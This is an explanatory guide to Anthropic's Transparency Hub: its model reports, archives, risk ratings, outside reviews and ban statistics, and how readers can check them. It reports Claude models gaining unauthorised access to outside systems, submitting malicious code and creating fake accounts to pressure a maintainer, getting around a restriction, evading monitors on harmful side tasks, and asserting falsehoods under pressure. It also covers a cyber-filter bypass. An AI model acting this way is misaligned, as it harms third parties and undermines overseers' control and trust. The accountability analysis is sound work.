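# Anthropic's Transparency Hub: what it discloses and how to check it

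## What the Transparency Hub is and where it came from

The Transparency Hub is the part of Anthropic's website where the San Francisco company, which develops the Claude AI models, reports on its own safety work. It has three pages. Model Report summarises the tests Anthropic ran on each model. System Trust and Reporting gives counts of banned accounts and child-safety reports, and links to reports on government requests for user data. On the Voluntary Commitments page, Anthropic describes how it meets public pledges that no law requires it to make. The Hub opened in February 2025, and Anthropic was still adding to it in October 2026.

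Anthropic writes everything on the Transparency Hub and decides when the text changes and which old versions stay online. The Hub is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic was willing to say publicly at a given time, but much weaker evidence that what it said is true.

Officials, business customers and critics use the Hub for different purposes. Officials come across it in filings such as Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a questionnaire on AI risk management. The first question was how the company defines and classifies AI risks, and Anthropic answered by referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Hub. Business customers are more likely to want the compliance documents, which are one click away. Critics go there for numbers. In October 2026, amid an outcry among developers over account bans, 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案*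 (2026) (the title begins, roughly, "Outrageous: Claude bans 11.4 million accounts in half a year") used figures that had been on the Hub since July to argue that Anthropic would rather wrongly ban ten thousand people than let one offender through.

### From a list of promises to a Hub

The Hub grew out of a plainer page that tracked Anthropic's promises. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex on 26 November 2024 that the company had "quietly published" a list of 72 promises from the previous 16 months. That period began in July 2023, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others agreed to AI safety pledges that the Biden administration had proposed. The page probably dates from 19 November 2024, the date at the top of an archived copy (Anthropic, 2024). MLex called it the "Voluntary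 Commitment Hub", but People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) gives its former name as "Tracking Voluntary Commitments".

Anthropic's policy chief told MLex that the company wanted to "walk the walk when you talk the talk", and that the list might be the start of a standard for AI providers. The archived copy groups the promises under eight documents, including the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the commitments from the AI summit in Seoul and an accord on elections from Munich. Because these documents overlap a good deal, Anthropic arranged the page by subject and put a line of "Related Commitments" under most passages, as it still does. This avoids repetition, but a reader who wants to follow one pledge may have to look in several places.

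The Hub itself followed on 27 February 2025. Plushcap, a site that catalogues company blog posts, lists the announcement under that date as *Introducing Anthropic's Transparency Hub*, at only 290 words. C# Corner's *Anthropic Launches Transparency Hub for AI Safety* follows the post closely enough to keep Anthropic's "we". In this version, Anthropic says that a fast-moving technology needs openness if people are to trust it, and that companies working on advanced AI have a responsibility to share their safety protocols while regulation is still evolving. Anthropic also wanted one structured place to address the many sets of documentation requirements it had to satisfy. It used the Hub this way seven weeks later, in its answer to the G7 questionnaire.

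Plushcap's summary of the post also mentions "continuous expansion", and all three pages have grown since. Model Report has grown most, because Anthropic adds summaries as it releases new models. The enforcement page has gained much less text, but its name and scope have changed. At launch Anthropic (2025) called it "Platform Security", though it covered bans, child-abuse material and police requests. By 7 August 2025 Anthropic (2025) had renamed it System Trust and Reporting and added a protocol for conversations in which users express suicidal thoughts or risk of self-harm. The version dated 29 January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) added a report under the EU's Digital Services Act and threat-intelligence reports, which describe how people have misused Claude, one of them about a cyber-espionage campaign. In July 2026 the company began to break down its child-safety reports by type.

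The Hub began as a list of voluntary promises, but it now also holds documents that Anthropic is required by law to publish. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* directs readers to the Hub for the templates that the Act requires.

### The three pages and the documents behind them

On the Model Report page, which Anthropic (2026) dated 2 October 2026, the reader selects a model and gets a short summary. The oldest entry is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the newest for Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2026. Each entry condenses a system card, the long technical document in which Anthropic sets out a new model's capabilities, known limitations and safety test results. (Older texts on the Hub also use the term "model card".)

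Understanding the entries requires some knowledge of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic first published it in September 2023, and the latest revision mentioned in the Hub's July 2026 text is from February 2026. The policy is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as real help with making a biological weapon, at which Anthropic says it will add stronger protections. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered sets of those protections, with higher numbers for stricter measures. They cover both the security of the model and the way the company deploys it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its first release under ASL-3.

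System Trust and Reporting, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 23 July 2026, mostly covers enforcement of the Usage Policy, the company's rules on what people may do with its products. Those rules change over time. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a revision, in force from 12 November 2026, that prohibits using Claude to build networks of fake websites meant to sway search engines and AI answers, and drops a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by campaigns. On the Model Report page, the "Acceptable Uses" entry for a model from early 2025 contains only a pointer to the Usage Policy, so a reader who follows it late in 2026 finds rules that did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

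Anthropic (2026) divides the Voluntary Commitments page into risk assessment, cybersecurity and privacy, public awareness and societal impact, followed by separate passages on child safety and sexual imagery, elections, and terrorist content. The page also briefly explains Risk Reports and the Frontier Compliance Framework. Risk Reports assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and come out every three to six months. Anthropic says they are subject to outside review. Anthropic uses the Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulation. The framework follows legal requirements, while the RSP reflects what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, so the two may differ.

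At the foot of the pages Anthropic links to material elsewhere on its sites:

- RSP Updates has past assessments of models and safeguards, along with plans for the policy.
- The Privacy Center covers data privacy. The Model Report page has no link to it, though the other two do.
- The Trust Center is for compliance and security, and it is where Anthropic puts attestations from the independent assessors who examine its security controls. A business customer doing due diligence will probably spend more time here than on the Hub.
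- The developer documentation has user guides, release notes and system prompts, which are the standing instructions Anthropic gives Claude in its own apps.

### Dates, half-years and archives

Each page has a date near the top. The figures on the System Trust and Reporting page cover January to June or July to December, and so far Anthropic has dated each new set three to eight weeks after the period ended. The reports on government requests lag by another six months. In July 2026, the newest one covered July to December 2025.

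Links to older versions of the System Trust and Reporting page appear below the ban and child-safety figures, with labels such as "July - December 2024 Reporting". They open PDFs of the whole page as it stood at the time, including its old title, and later PDFs contain links to earlier ones. The Voluntary Commitments page has its archives at the very bottom, one for each half-year since January 2025. The newest has the heading "January - June 2026" but the link text "July to December 2025", so a reader may need to open the file and check the date inside.

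Even the "Last updated" date on a page can be misleading. The archived commitments page labeled "Nov 19, 2024" has a passage on the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude at work, which the company launched on 10 February 2025. It also mentions ISO 42001, an international certification that Anthropic announced in January 2025, and has the Transparency Hub's name across the top. Anthropic must have edited the page for months without changing the date. Something similar seems to have happened in 2026, when the page dated 29 January linked to a Digital Services Act overview from February. A "Last updated" date is best read only as the earliest date the text could have.

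The Model Report page has no archive at its foot. Old entries stay up, but Anthropic edits them. In a copy of the page from June 2025, Anthropic (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 a knowledge cutoff of March 2025 and described their knowledge as most extensive and reliable up to that month. The entry now gives March 2025 as the cutoff for training data and January 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge. Anthropic has also replaced the list of places where customers could use the two models with a line saying they are retired. Both edits are reasonable, and the one about knowledge is probably a correction. But Anthropic did not note that change on the page, so a reader who has only the current version cannot know that it once gave customers a later date for reliable knowledge.

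Any version of a page that was live only between two archived copies is lost unless someone outside the company saved it. The clearest example is the White House pledges, which People of Color in Tech reported had disappeared from the commitments page by early March 2025. The archive doesn't show this removal, because the pledges appear in both the copy labeled November 2024 and the next available one, which Anthropic (2025) dated 28 August 2025.

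This matters most where other documents rely on the Hub. In both of those archived copies, the "Risk Identification" section lists RSP thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research, so it very likely listed the same ones in April 2025, when Anthropic cited it to the G7. Anthropic has not refiled its answer, but an official who follows the reference now will find different RSP thresholds, which cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. Radiological and nuclear threats have moved to the Frontier Compliance Framework.

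### Three checks

Anthropic writes the Hub and can change it, so a reader who wants to rely on a statement there has to check it against something else. There are three practical ways to do this.

One way to check the hub is to compare a summary with its source document. For a model report, the source is the system card. Anthropic has made this comparison easier over time, and the entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 lists section numbers beside many of its results so that readers can go straight to the full version. For the commitments page, the source is the pledge itself, and Anthropic encourages readers to consult the complete texts. This check is good at catching omissions and flattering selection, but it cannot catch a badly designed test, because the same company ran the test and wrote both accounts of it.

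Another way to check the page is to compare it with its earlier versions. In the personal data passage of the archived text labelled November 2024, Anthropic wrote that by default it did not train its models on what free users, paying subscribers or developers typed, or on Claude's replies. In the July 2026 text, Anthropic writes that customers "can choose to opt-out of model training through their account settings". An opt-out only makes sense if training is otherwise on for at least some customers, so the default has changed for them. Each passage sounds reassuring on its own, and neither version mentions the change.

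The remaining check is to look for an outside party that has tested the claim. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, an outside assessment, gives Anthropic a point for disclosing how it acquires training data, based on a paragraph from Anthropic's own Claude 4 system card. That is a fair way to score disclosure, but it doesn't show whether the paragraph is accurate. Bodies that have run their own tests on Claude are better placed to judge accuracy. Anthropic names three on the commitments page: the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, an independent evaluation group. The US center has since been renamed, and the Model Report page uses the new name, so a search may need both. The Hub offers only Anthropic's word that these groups took part, so the reader also needs what each tester published, including how much access Anthropic gave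 it.

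## Reading a model report against its sources

The Model Report entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is typical of the current format. Some fields only point to other sources; the benchmark results, for example, are in section 8 of the system card. Under architecture and training, Anthropic writes that it pretrained the model on "large, diverse datasets" and then trained it further to match the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Every entry since April 2026 includes a version of that sentence, and none gives the model's size, the amount of data or the computing power.

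The rest is test results, which for Sonnet 5.5 cover political even-handedness, honesty and the RSP evaluations. To test even-handedness, Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite political sides, and had another Claude model judge whether both got an equally good answer. Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% through the API, the service developers use, compared with 86.2% for Sonnet 5. The honesty results are more mixed. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 gave slightly more wrong answers to factual questions than Sonnet 5 and did worse on MASK, a public test of whether a model under pressure will assert things it believes are false.

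A Claude model that grades another Claude model may share its blind spots. In one cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5.1, the model judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. Anthropic discloses this in the last sentence of a long paragraph.

The subjects also change from entry to entry. Anthropic picked elections and safety in agentic work (tasks where the model acts on a computer by itself) for Claude Haiku 5.5, and disordered eating and attempts to break out of a sandbox for Claude Opus 5.5. These three models came out within weeks of each other, yet a customer choosing between them can compare little except the RSP results. OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, as it opened in May 2025, made comparison easier because it was arranged by test, with OpenAI's models side by side. Google DeepMind's model cards each cover one model, as Anthropic's entries do.

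Some claims in the entries concern the system prompts that Anthropic publishes in its developer documentation. Before launching Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping. Anthropic added language to the claude.ai system prompt to steer Claude away from this, and reports that the change partly worked. Readers can check that the language is there, but they can't tell from the prompt whether it works. Apps built on the API don't get this prompt, so they lack such language unless their developers add something similar.

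The RSP results for Sonnet 5.5 rest on a comparison with Opus 5.5. Anthropic treats Sonnet as reaching CB-1, the threshold for significantly helping someone with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. It finds that Sonnet stays below the higher thresholds, which cover novel weapons and the automation of research, because Opus is more capable on most tests and stays below them too. The two models are close on Anthropic's combined capability index, where Sonnet scores 167.93 and Opus scores 169.12. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the Sonnet entry only as reliable as the Opus entry.

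### Opus 5.5 beside its system card

The Hub's entry for Opus 5.5 includes some unfavorable results, such as that the model was more likely than Opus 5 to comment on users' bodies when they shared photos. But the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 lists regressions that the entry omits. In long conversations, the model did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations. In tests of agentic work, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

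Some of the missing figures are in the Hub's entry for a different model. The Haiku 5.5 entry compares that model with Anthropic's larger ones and reports that Opus 5.5 refused 79.5% of 112 harmful computer tasks. The entry for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gives 88.39% for what seems to be the same test. The three areas of harm match, and 99 out of 112 tasks is 88.39%. If it is the same test, Opus 5.5 complied with ten more of the harmful tasks than Opus 4.5, though Anthropic may have changed the setup in between.

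The Haiku 5.5 entry has another such figure, from tests of whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor noticing. In the Opus 5.5 entry, Anthropic writes that monitors almost always caught the model when they could read its reasoning, which is how Anthropic's monitoring works in practice. The Haiku 5.5 entry adds that with the reasoning hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test, compared with 6% for Haiku 5.5. The entries for the next few models are worth reading along with a model's own.

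Two other cards include qualifications that the Hub omits. On the Hub, Anthropic writes that an automated audit found Mythos 5.1 "somewhat more honest" than earlier models. The model's system card says it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows are false. Both findings can be true because they come from different tests, but a business that writes its own system prompts needs to know the second. On the Hub, Anthropic also rates Claude Sonnet 5's alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways Anthropic did not intend, as "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 gives the same rating but adds "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

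System cards also change after publication, but they can include a changelog. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) has an entry dated 25 June 2026 that corrects the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low", to match a later section. The Model Report page has no changelog.

### A worked example: the Claude Opus 4 bioweapons trial

The most striking numbers in the entry for Claude Opus 4, the first ASL-3 release, come from a controlled trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and other participants also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic gives these scores:

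| Group | Score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | about 1.7 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | about 2.5 |

The figures match those in an earlier version of the page, which Anthropic dated 3 June 2025.

The "2.5 times" is 63 divided by 25, and it is much less certain than it looks because the control group's margin of 13 points is about half its score. If the errors are independent, the usual formula gives ratios of roughly 2.5 ± 1.4 for Opus 4 and 1.7 ± 1.0 for Sonnet 4. The differences in score are easier to interpret. Opus 4 added 38 ± 18 points, so the help was probably real. Sonnet 4 added 17 ± 17 points, which is hard to distinguish from no help. These estimates are also rough, because Anthropic doesn't explain in the entry what "±" means. If it is the spread among participants, the averages are more certain than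 these calculations suggest.

The entry also omits the number of participants, the marking scheme and the score that would have alarmed Anthropic. Readers can look for these in the system card. Another entry on the Hub gives some idea of the setup. In similar trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gave people 12 hours over two days to draft a plan.

The average score may not even be the right measure. In a later trial, with experts, Claude Opus 4.5 raised scores substantially and reduced critical errors, but Anthropic reports that the remaining errors still "yielded non-viable protocols". A plan can earn most of the marks and still fail at one essential step. Anthropic does not mention critical errors in the Opus 4 entry, so the 63% average could reflect plans that were nearly workable or plans that would never work.

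Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution. It decided, partly because of results on several evaluations, that it "couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards", so the trial should not be read as proof that Opus 4 had crossed a danger line. Anthropic explains this more clearly in the entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5, four months later, where it says it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold. In the Opus 4 entry, Anthropic describes the protections only as stronger and links to a separate report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*.

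### How the entries have changed

No later entry has scores like these for a bioweapons trial. Anthropic describes the human trials for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 only in words. It relied on automated tests alone for the smaller Haiku 5.5 because it considered the model not to be at the frontier.

The evidence on automated research has changed as well. Through 2025 and into 2026, Anthropic mainly asked its own researchers whether Claude could replace a junior colleague. None of the 7 asked about Sonnet 4.5 thought so, and neither did any of the 18 asked about Opus 4.5 or the 16 asked about Opus 4.6. By then the model had maxed out most of the automated tests meant to show that it was below the threshold. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports a score of 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems its staff had solved, and sets the threshold for replacing research staff at about 85%. A score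 with a stated threshold is better evidence than a poll of employees, but outsiders can't run the test, and Anthropic chose the threshold.

Anthropic has stopped publishing some other information altogether. The Opus 5 entry, from July 2026, listed where customers could get the model, its knowledge cutoff (May 2026), and the cloud services and software used to develop it, including Microsoft Azure for the first time. Starting with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, entries omit all of these fields. Anthropic had already left some of them out for particular models, such as the restricted Mythos Preview, but they are now missing even for models on general sale. The loss of the knowledge cutoff probably matters most to ordinary users, who need to know how out of date a model's answers might be.

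The Model Report page also lags behind Anthropic's announcements. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Anthropic's newest models on 9 November, but a copy of the page that appears to date from 28 November, 19 days later, had no entry for either. The date shown on the page was still 2 October, although it had an entry for Haiku 5.5, which came out on 7 October according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026).

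Small errors suggest that staff assemble the entries by copying. The Sonnet 5 entry attributes its results to the "Claude 4.8 system card". In the Fable 5.1 entry, a section on coding agents opens with two sentences that belong to a test of political influence campaigns. The Mythos 5.1 entry names a university "UC Santa 50 Barbara", where the 50 is probably a stray page number. These errors are minor, but they are a good reason to take any important figure from the system card.

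### Training data and the crawler

The statement on user data has changed four times since the first entry. This is what Anthropic gives as the user data in each model's training mix:

| Entries | Released | User data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | None |
| Claude 4 to Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 to February 2026 | From users who "have opted in" |
| Mythos Preview to Sonnet 5 | April to June 2026 | Not mentioned |
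| Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 | July to September 2026 | "User data", unqualified |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | September to October 2026 | Feedback, bug reports and data users "explicitly permitted" |

Anthropic probably didn't stop using such data between April and June 2026, even though it left the data out of its entries. Paid contractors disappear from the list at the same point, which suggests that someone shortened the text. The latest wording is the most specific, but it is hard to reconcile with the commitments page, where Anthropic says customers can opt out of training. Perhaps Anthropic counts leaving the setting on as permission, but it doesn't explain this in the entries.

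Only the oldest entry, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mentions Anthropic's web crawler. Anthropic writes there that it follows industry practice on robots.txt, the file in which a website's operator states what crawlers may visit. Stanford CRFM quotes a fuller passage from the Claude 4 system card, where Anthropic states that the crawler does not go behind passwords, logins or CAPTCHA checks, and that site owners can identify its visits. Site owners need Anthropic's help pages to find the crawler's name, ClaudeBot, and instructions for blocking it.

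Stanford CRFM assessed Anthropic for its 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies one or zero on each of a series of specific questions. On the first 18, all about data, Anthropic got three points, for disclosing its methods of acquiring data, for disclosing its crawler and for telling users how it uses their data. It got none for the main public datasets, the licensed sources, the pay of data workers or the amount of data. Anthropic usually answered that the information is proprietary. On licensed sources, it added that disclosure "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". That is a fair point, but disclosure would let a publisher find out whether its work is in the training data.

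The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), an Irish research group, evaluated a different document, the public summary of training data that EU law requires. Its evaluation of 4 August, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives the summary 56.45% for transparency, a C, and 48.92% for usefulness, a D+. The account of data processing got 90% for transparency, while those of public and private datasets got about 35%. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is the only dataset that Anthropic describes individually. AIAL was satisfied with the description of the crawlers but wanted more on what they had collected. It also found no list of the services from which Anthropic takes user data, so people outside the company can't tell which Claude products supply training data. Stanford CRFM had withheld a point for much the same reason.

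### Outside testers on the Hub

Anthropic describes outside testing in most detail when security firms did the work, and a reader can judge from these accounts how hard the testers tried and what they found. For Fable 5, Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs got past the cybersecurity filters with a single method. The method took five days to adapt to the launch version and let the model exploit a flaw in Firefox. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. Anthropic discloses that these firms mostly tested Opus 4.8 with very similar filters, rather than Fable 5.

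Anthropic writes much less about government bodies and METR. It names the UK AI Security Institute and the US center as partners in building a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. In the Sonnet 4.5 entry, it says the UK institute "reached similar conclusions using their own methods" about the model's safety. For Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it says METR's testing was "consistent with" Anthropic's own view on automated research. Anthropic doesn't say in the entries how long these bodies had, what access they got or what they were unsure of.

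The Claude Mythos 5 entry is the clearest case of a missing result. In a July 2026 test by the UK institute, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the incident that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and says no harm resulted. Months later, the entry still had nothing about the incident, although Anthropic refers to "recently disclosed incidents" in the entries for newer models.

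Those incidents include some from Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had put them online. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August while preparing material for METR, an outside reviewer, in a set of transcripts its first search had missed. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

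Anthropic now publishes more of this kind of material separately. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of an effort to report on model behaviour more often than system cards and Risk Reports allow. It includes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Someone who reads only the model reports will miss these cases.

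### The "low" alignment risk and METR's reviews

In entries since September 2026, Anthropic rates alignment risk as low. It says it raised its estimate from "very low" in August because the incidents had made it less certain. The older entries for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 still show "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives the full argument in eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being noticed. Others concern how likely it is that training has produced hidden bad motives, and whether monitoring would catch them. Anthropic also lists weaknesses, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

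METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and little on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

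METR accepts the Hub's "low" level, but its agreement depends on what the models cannot yet do, which may change. In the Fable 5.1 entry, Anthropic reports "somewhat stronger covert capabilities than prior models".

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes but didn't change the conclusions. The late-November copy of the Model Report page still had the "low" rating, with no mention of METR's criticism.

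On automated research, METR has disagreed with Anthropic more directly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models up to Opus 4.6. Anthropic provided a private version of the August report and a lot of other internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

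That fits poorly with the Hub, where Anthropic cites METR in support of its finding that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had not crossed the RSP threshold for automated research. METR's doubt was about earlier models, and the two thresholds may not be identical. But Anthropic considers the September models at least as capable in this area as Mythos 5, which was already out in July. Readers should check the November review before taking METR's name in those entries as an endorsement.

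In a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

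## Reading the figures on bans, child safety and government requests

Anthropic shows only the latest half-year on the System Trust and Reporting page, so anyone who wants a trend has to copy the older numbers out of the archived PDFs. For bans they come to this:

| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Successful share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
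| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The percentages are approximate because they are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures. From late 2025 to early 2026, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. At the old success rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000. Perhaps the new bans were less accurate or the reviewers became more lenient; the figures fit either explanation.

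The 10.6% is the share of appeals that succeeded. It probably overstates the share of bans that were mistakes, because the people who appeal are not typical of the people Anthropic bans. A paying customer who did nothing wrong has good reason to appeal, while a spammer with a script will usually just open another account. Dividing successful appeals by all bans gives 0.4%, which is probably too low because it treats everyone who never appealed as rightly banned. On 11.4 million bans, those two rates would mean 1.2 million mistakes or 42,000, and nothing on the Hub narrows that range.

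Anthropic also judges the appeals itself, and it doesn't say whether all 42,000 reversals came from the 398,000 appeals in the same half-year. It warns on its help page for banned users that replies are taking longer than normal, so some appeals are probably decided in the next period.

The same help page lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and violations of the terms of service. The Hub doesn't break bans down by reason, so its total combines people who signed up from an unsupported country with people who tried to write ransomware. Anthropic also leaves out the countries and products involved, and the number of duplicate or automated accounts. It doesn't give the total number of accounts either, so readers can't calculate what share the 11.4 million represents.

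The duplicates could matter a great deal, because a single operator can add thousands of bans to the total. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. They went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans an account in such a network, a new one replaces it. However, 24,000 accounts are only about 0.2% of the bans in early 2026.

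### The jump in early 2026

Anthropic does not explain on the Hub why bans rose so much, but growth is one possible reason. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives the company's revenue as $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $11.555 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue rose slightly more than eightfold, about as much as bans did. But revenue is a poor stand-in for the number of accounts, because existing customers may have spent more.

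Stricter enforcement of the location rules is another possible explanation. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) was aimed at companies from places such as China that reached Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic has since increased its detection, for example by checking the time zone on a user's computer, and now targets services that relay requests through overseas accounts. These services need many accounts, so acting against them could quickly lead to many bans. Anthropic has published nothing that shows how many bans resulted from this enforcement.

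Identity checks are a less likely explanation. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had begun asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie. A spokesperson said the checks applied to "a small number of cases" in which activity looked fraudulent or abusive.

### Complaints from banned customers

PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints in February from subscribers to the $200-a-month Max plan who said they had been banned without warning. One said the ban came right after they renewed for 12 months, and that they had only used Claude Code to build an app for tracking usage. Nobody outside Anthropic can check these claims against what its systems had detected.

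The case of Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, is better documented. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that Belo lost more than 60 accounts at once, along with its staff's conversation histories and integrations. Anthropic said by email that automated systems had detected signs of Usage Policy violations and that these "were, in turn, reviewed by our team", but it did not name the rule. Belo could appeal only through a Google Form. Anthropic later restored access, and Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, wrote that it was apparently a false positive. If Molina is right, Anthropic's human reviewers missed the error.

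The case also shows a problem with the statistics, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it would count this as one ban or more than 60, or whether one form from the company would count as one appeal. If bans are counted by account and appeals by form, bans on large organisations lower the appeal rate.

Anthropic's help page addresses some of these complaints. Banned users can still log in to export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review from the same screen.

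### Changes to the rules

In its first two sets of figures, for July 2024 to June 2025, Anthropic listed only Usage Policy violations as grounds for a ban. In January 2026 it added violations of its terms of service and Supported Region Policy. It may already have been banning people on those grounds and changed only the description. Either way, the wider wording already applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025, so it can't explain the jump that followed.

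The Usage Policy changed on 15 September 2025, in the middle of a reporting period. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) covers cybersecurity and agentic use, and Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* notes that the political rules changed too. That version was in force throughout the first half of 2026, so the jump did not coincide with a policy change either.

The revision of 12 November 2026 could affect the figures more. As Rijo points out, Anthropic used to act "if we learn" that a customer had violated the policy, and can now act "if we suspect" a violation. A ban can therefore follow the rules even when the customer did nothing wrong, which makes it less clear what a successful appeal means. Anthropic also added warnings and usage limits to the policy's list of responses. The Hub's figures include neither, so if Anthropic uses them in place of bans,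 the ban total will fall even if customers behave the same.

Some of the new rules will probably produce few bans. The revision prohibits sustained cruelty towards Claude, but CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as saying this will apply only in "extreme cases". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also covers people who use Claude inside another company's product, many of whom have no Anthropic account to ban.

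The next figures, for July to December 2026, will combine more than four months under the old policy with seven weeks under the new one.

### How Anthropic finds violations

Anthropic describes its methods in more detail in the overview of its report under the EU's Digital Services Act. It says its classifiers are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to look for particular kinds of violation during a conversation, and that several can run at once. Anthropic and the outside company that provides Claude's web search also block links to illegal material.

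The numbers are in a separate spreadsheet, and readers can't match them to the ban figures on the Hub. They cover only May to December 2025 and the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act. Anthropic says the EU's templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, published under the same law, covers the whole year.

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. To find it, Anthropic built Clio, which it described in a December 2024 research paper. A Claude model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that are too small to protect people's privacy. Without reading each conversation, staff can then see, for example, that many accounts are producing the same kind of spam. To ban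 anyone, they still have to trace the group back to individual accounts.

Outsiders can study the published method and try a similar one on public collections of chats. But they can't see how Anthropic runs Clio on real conversations, so they have to take Anthropic's word that the summaries contain no personal details and that the company limits who can open the originals.

### Serious cases and large customers

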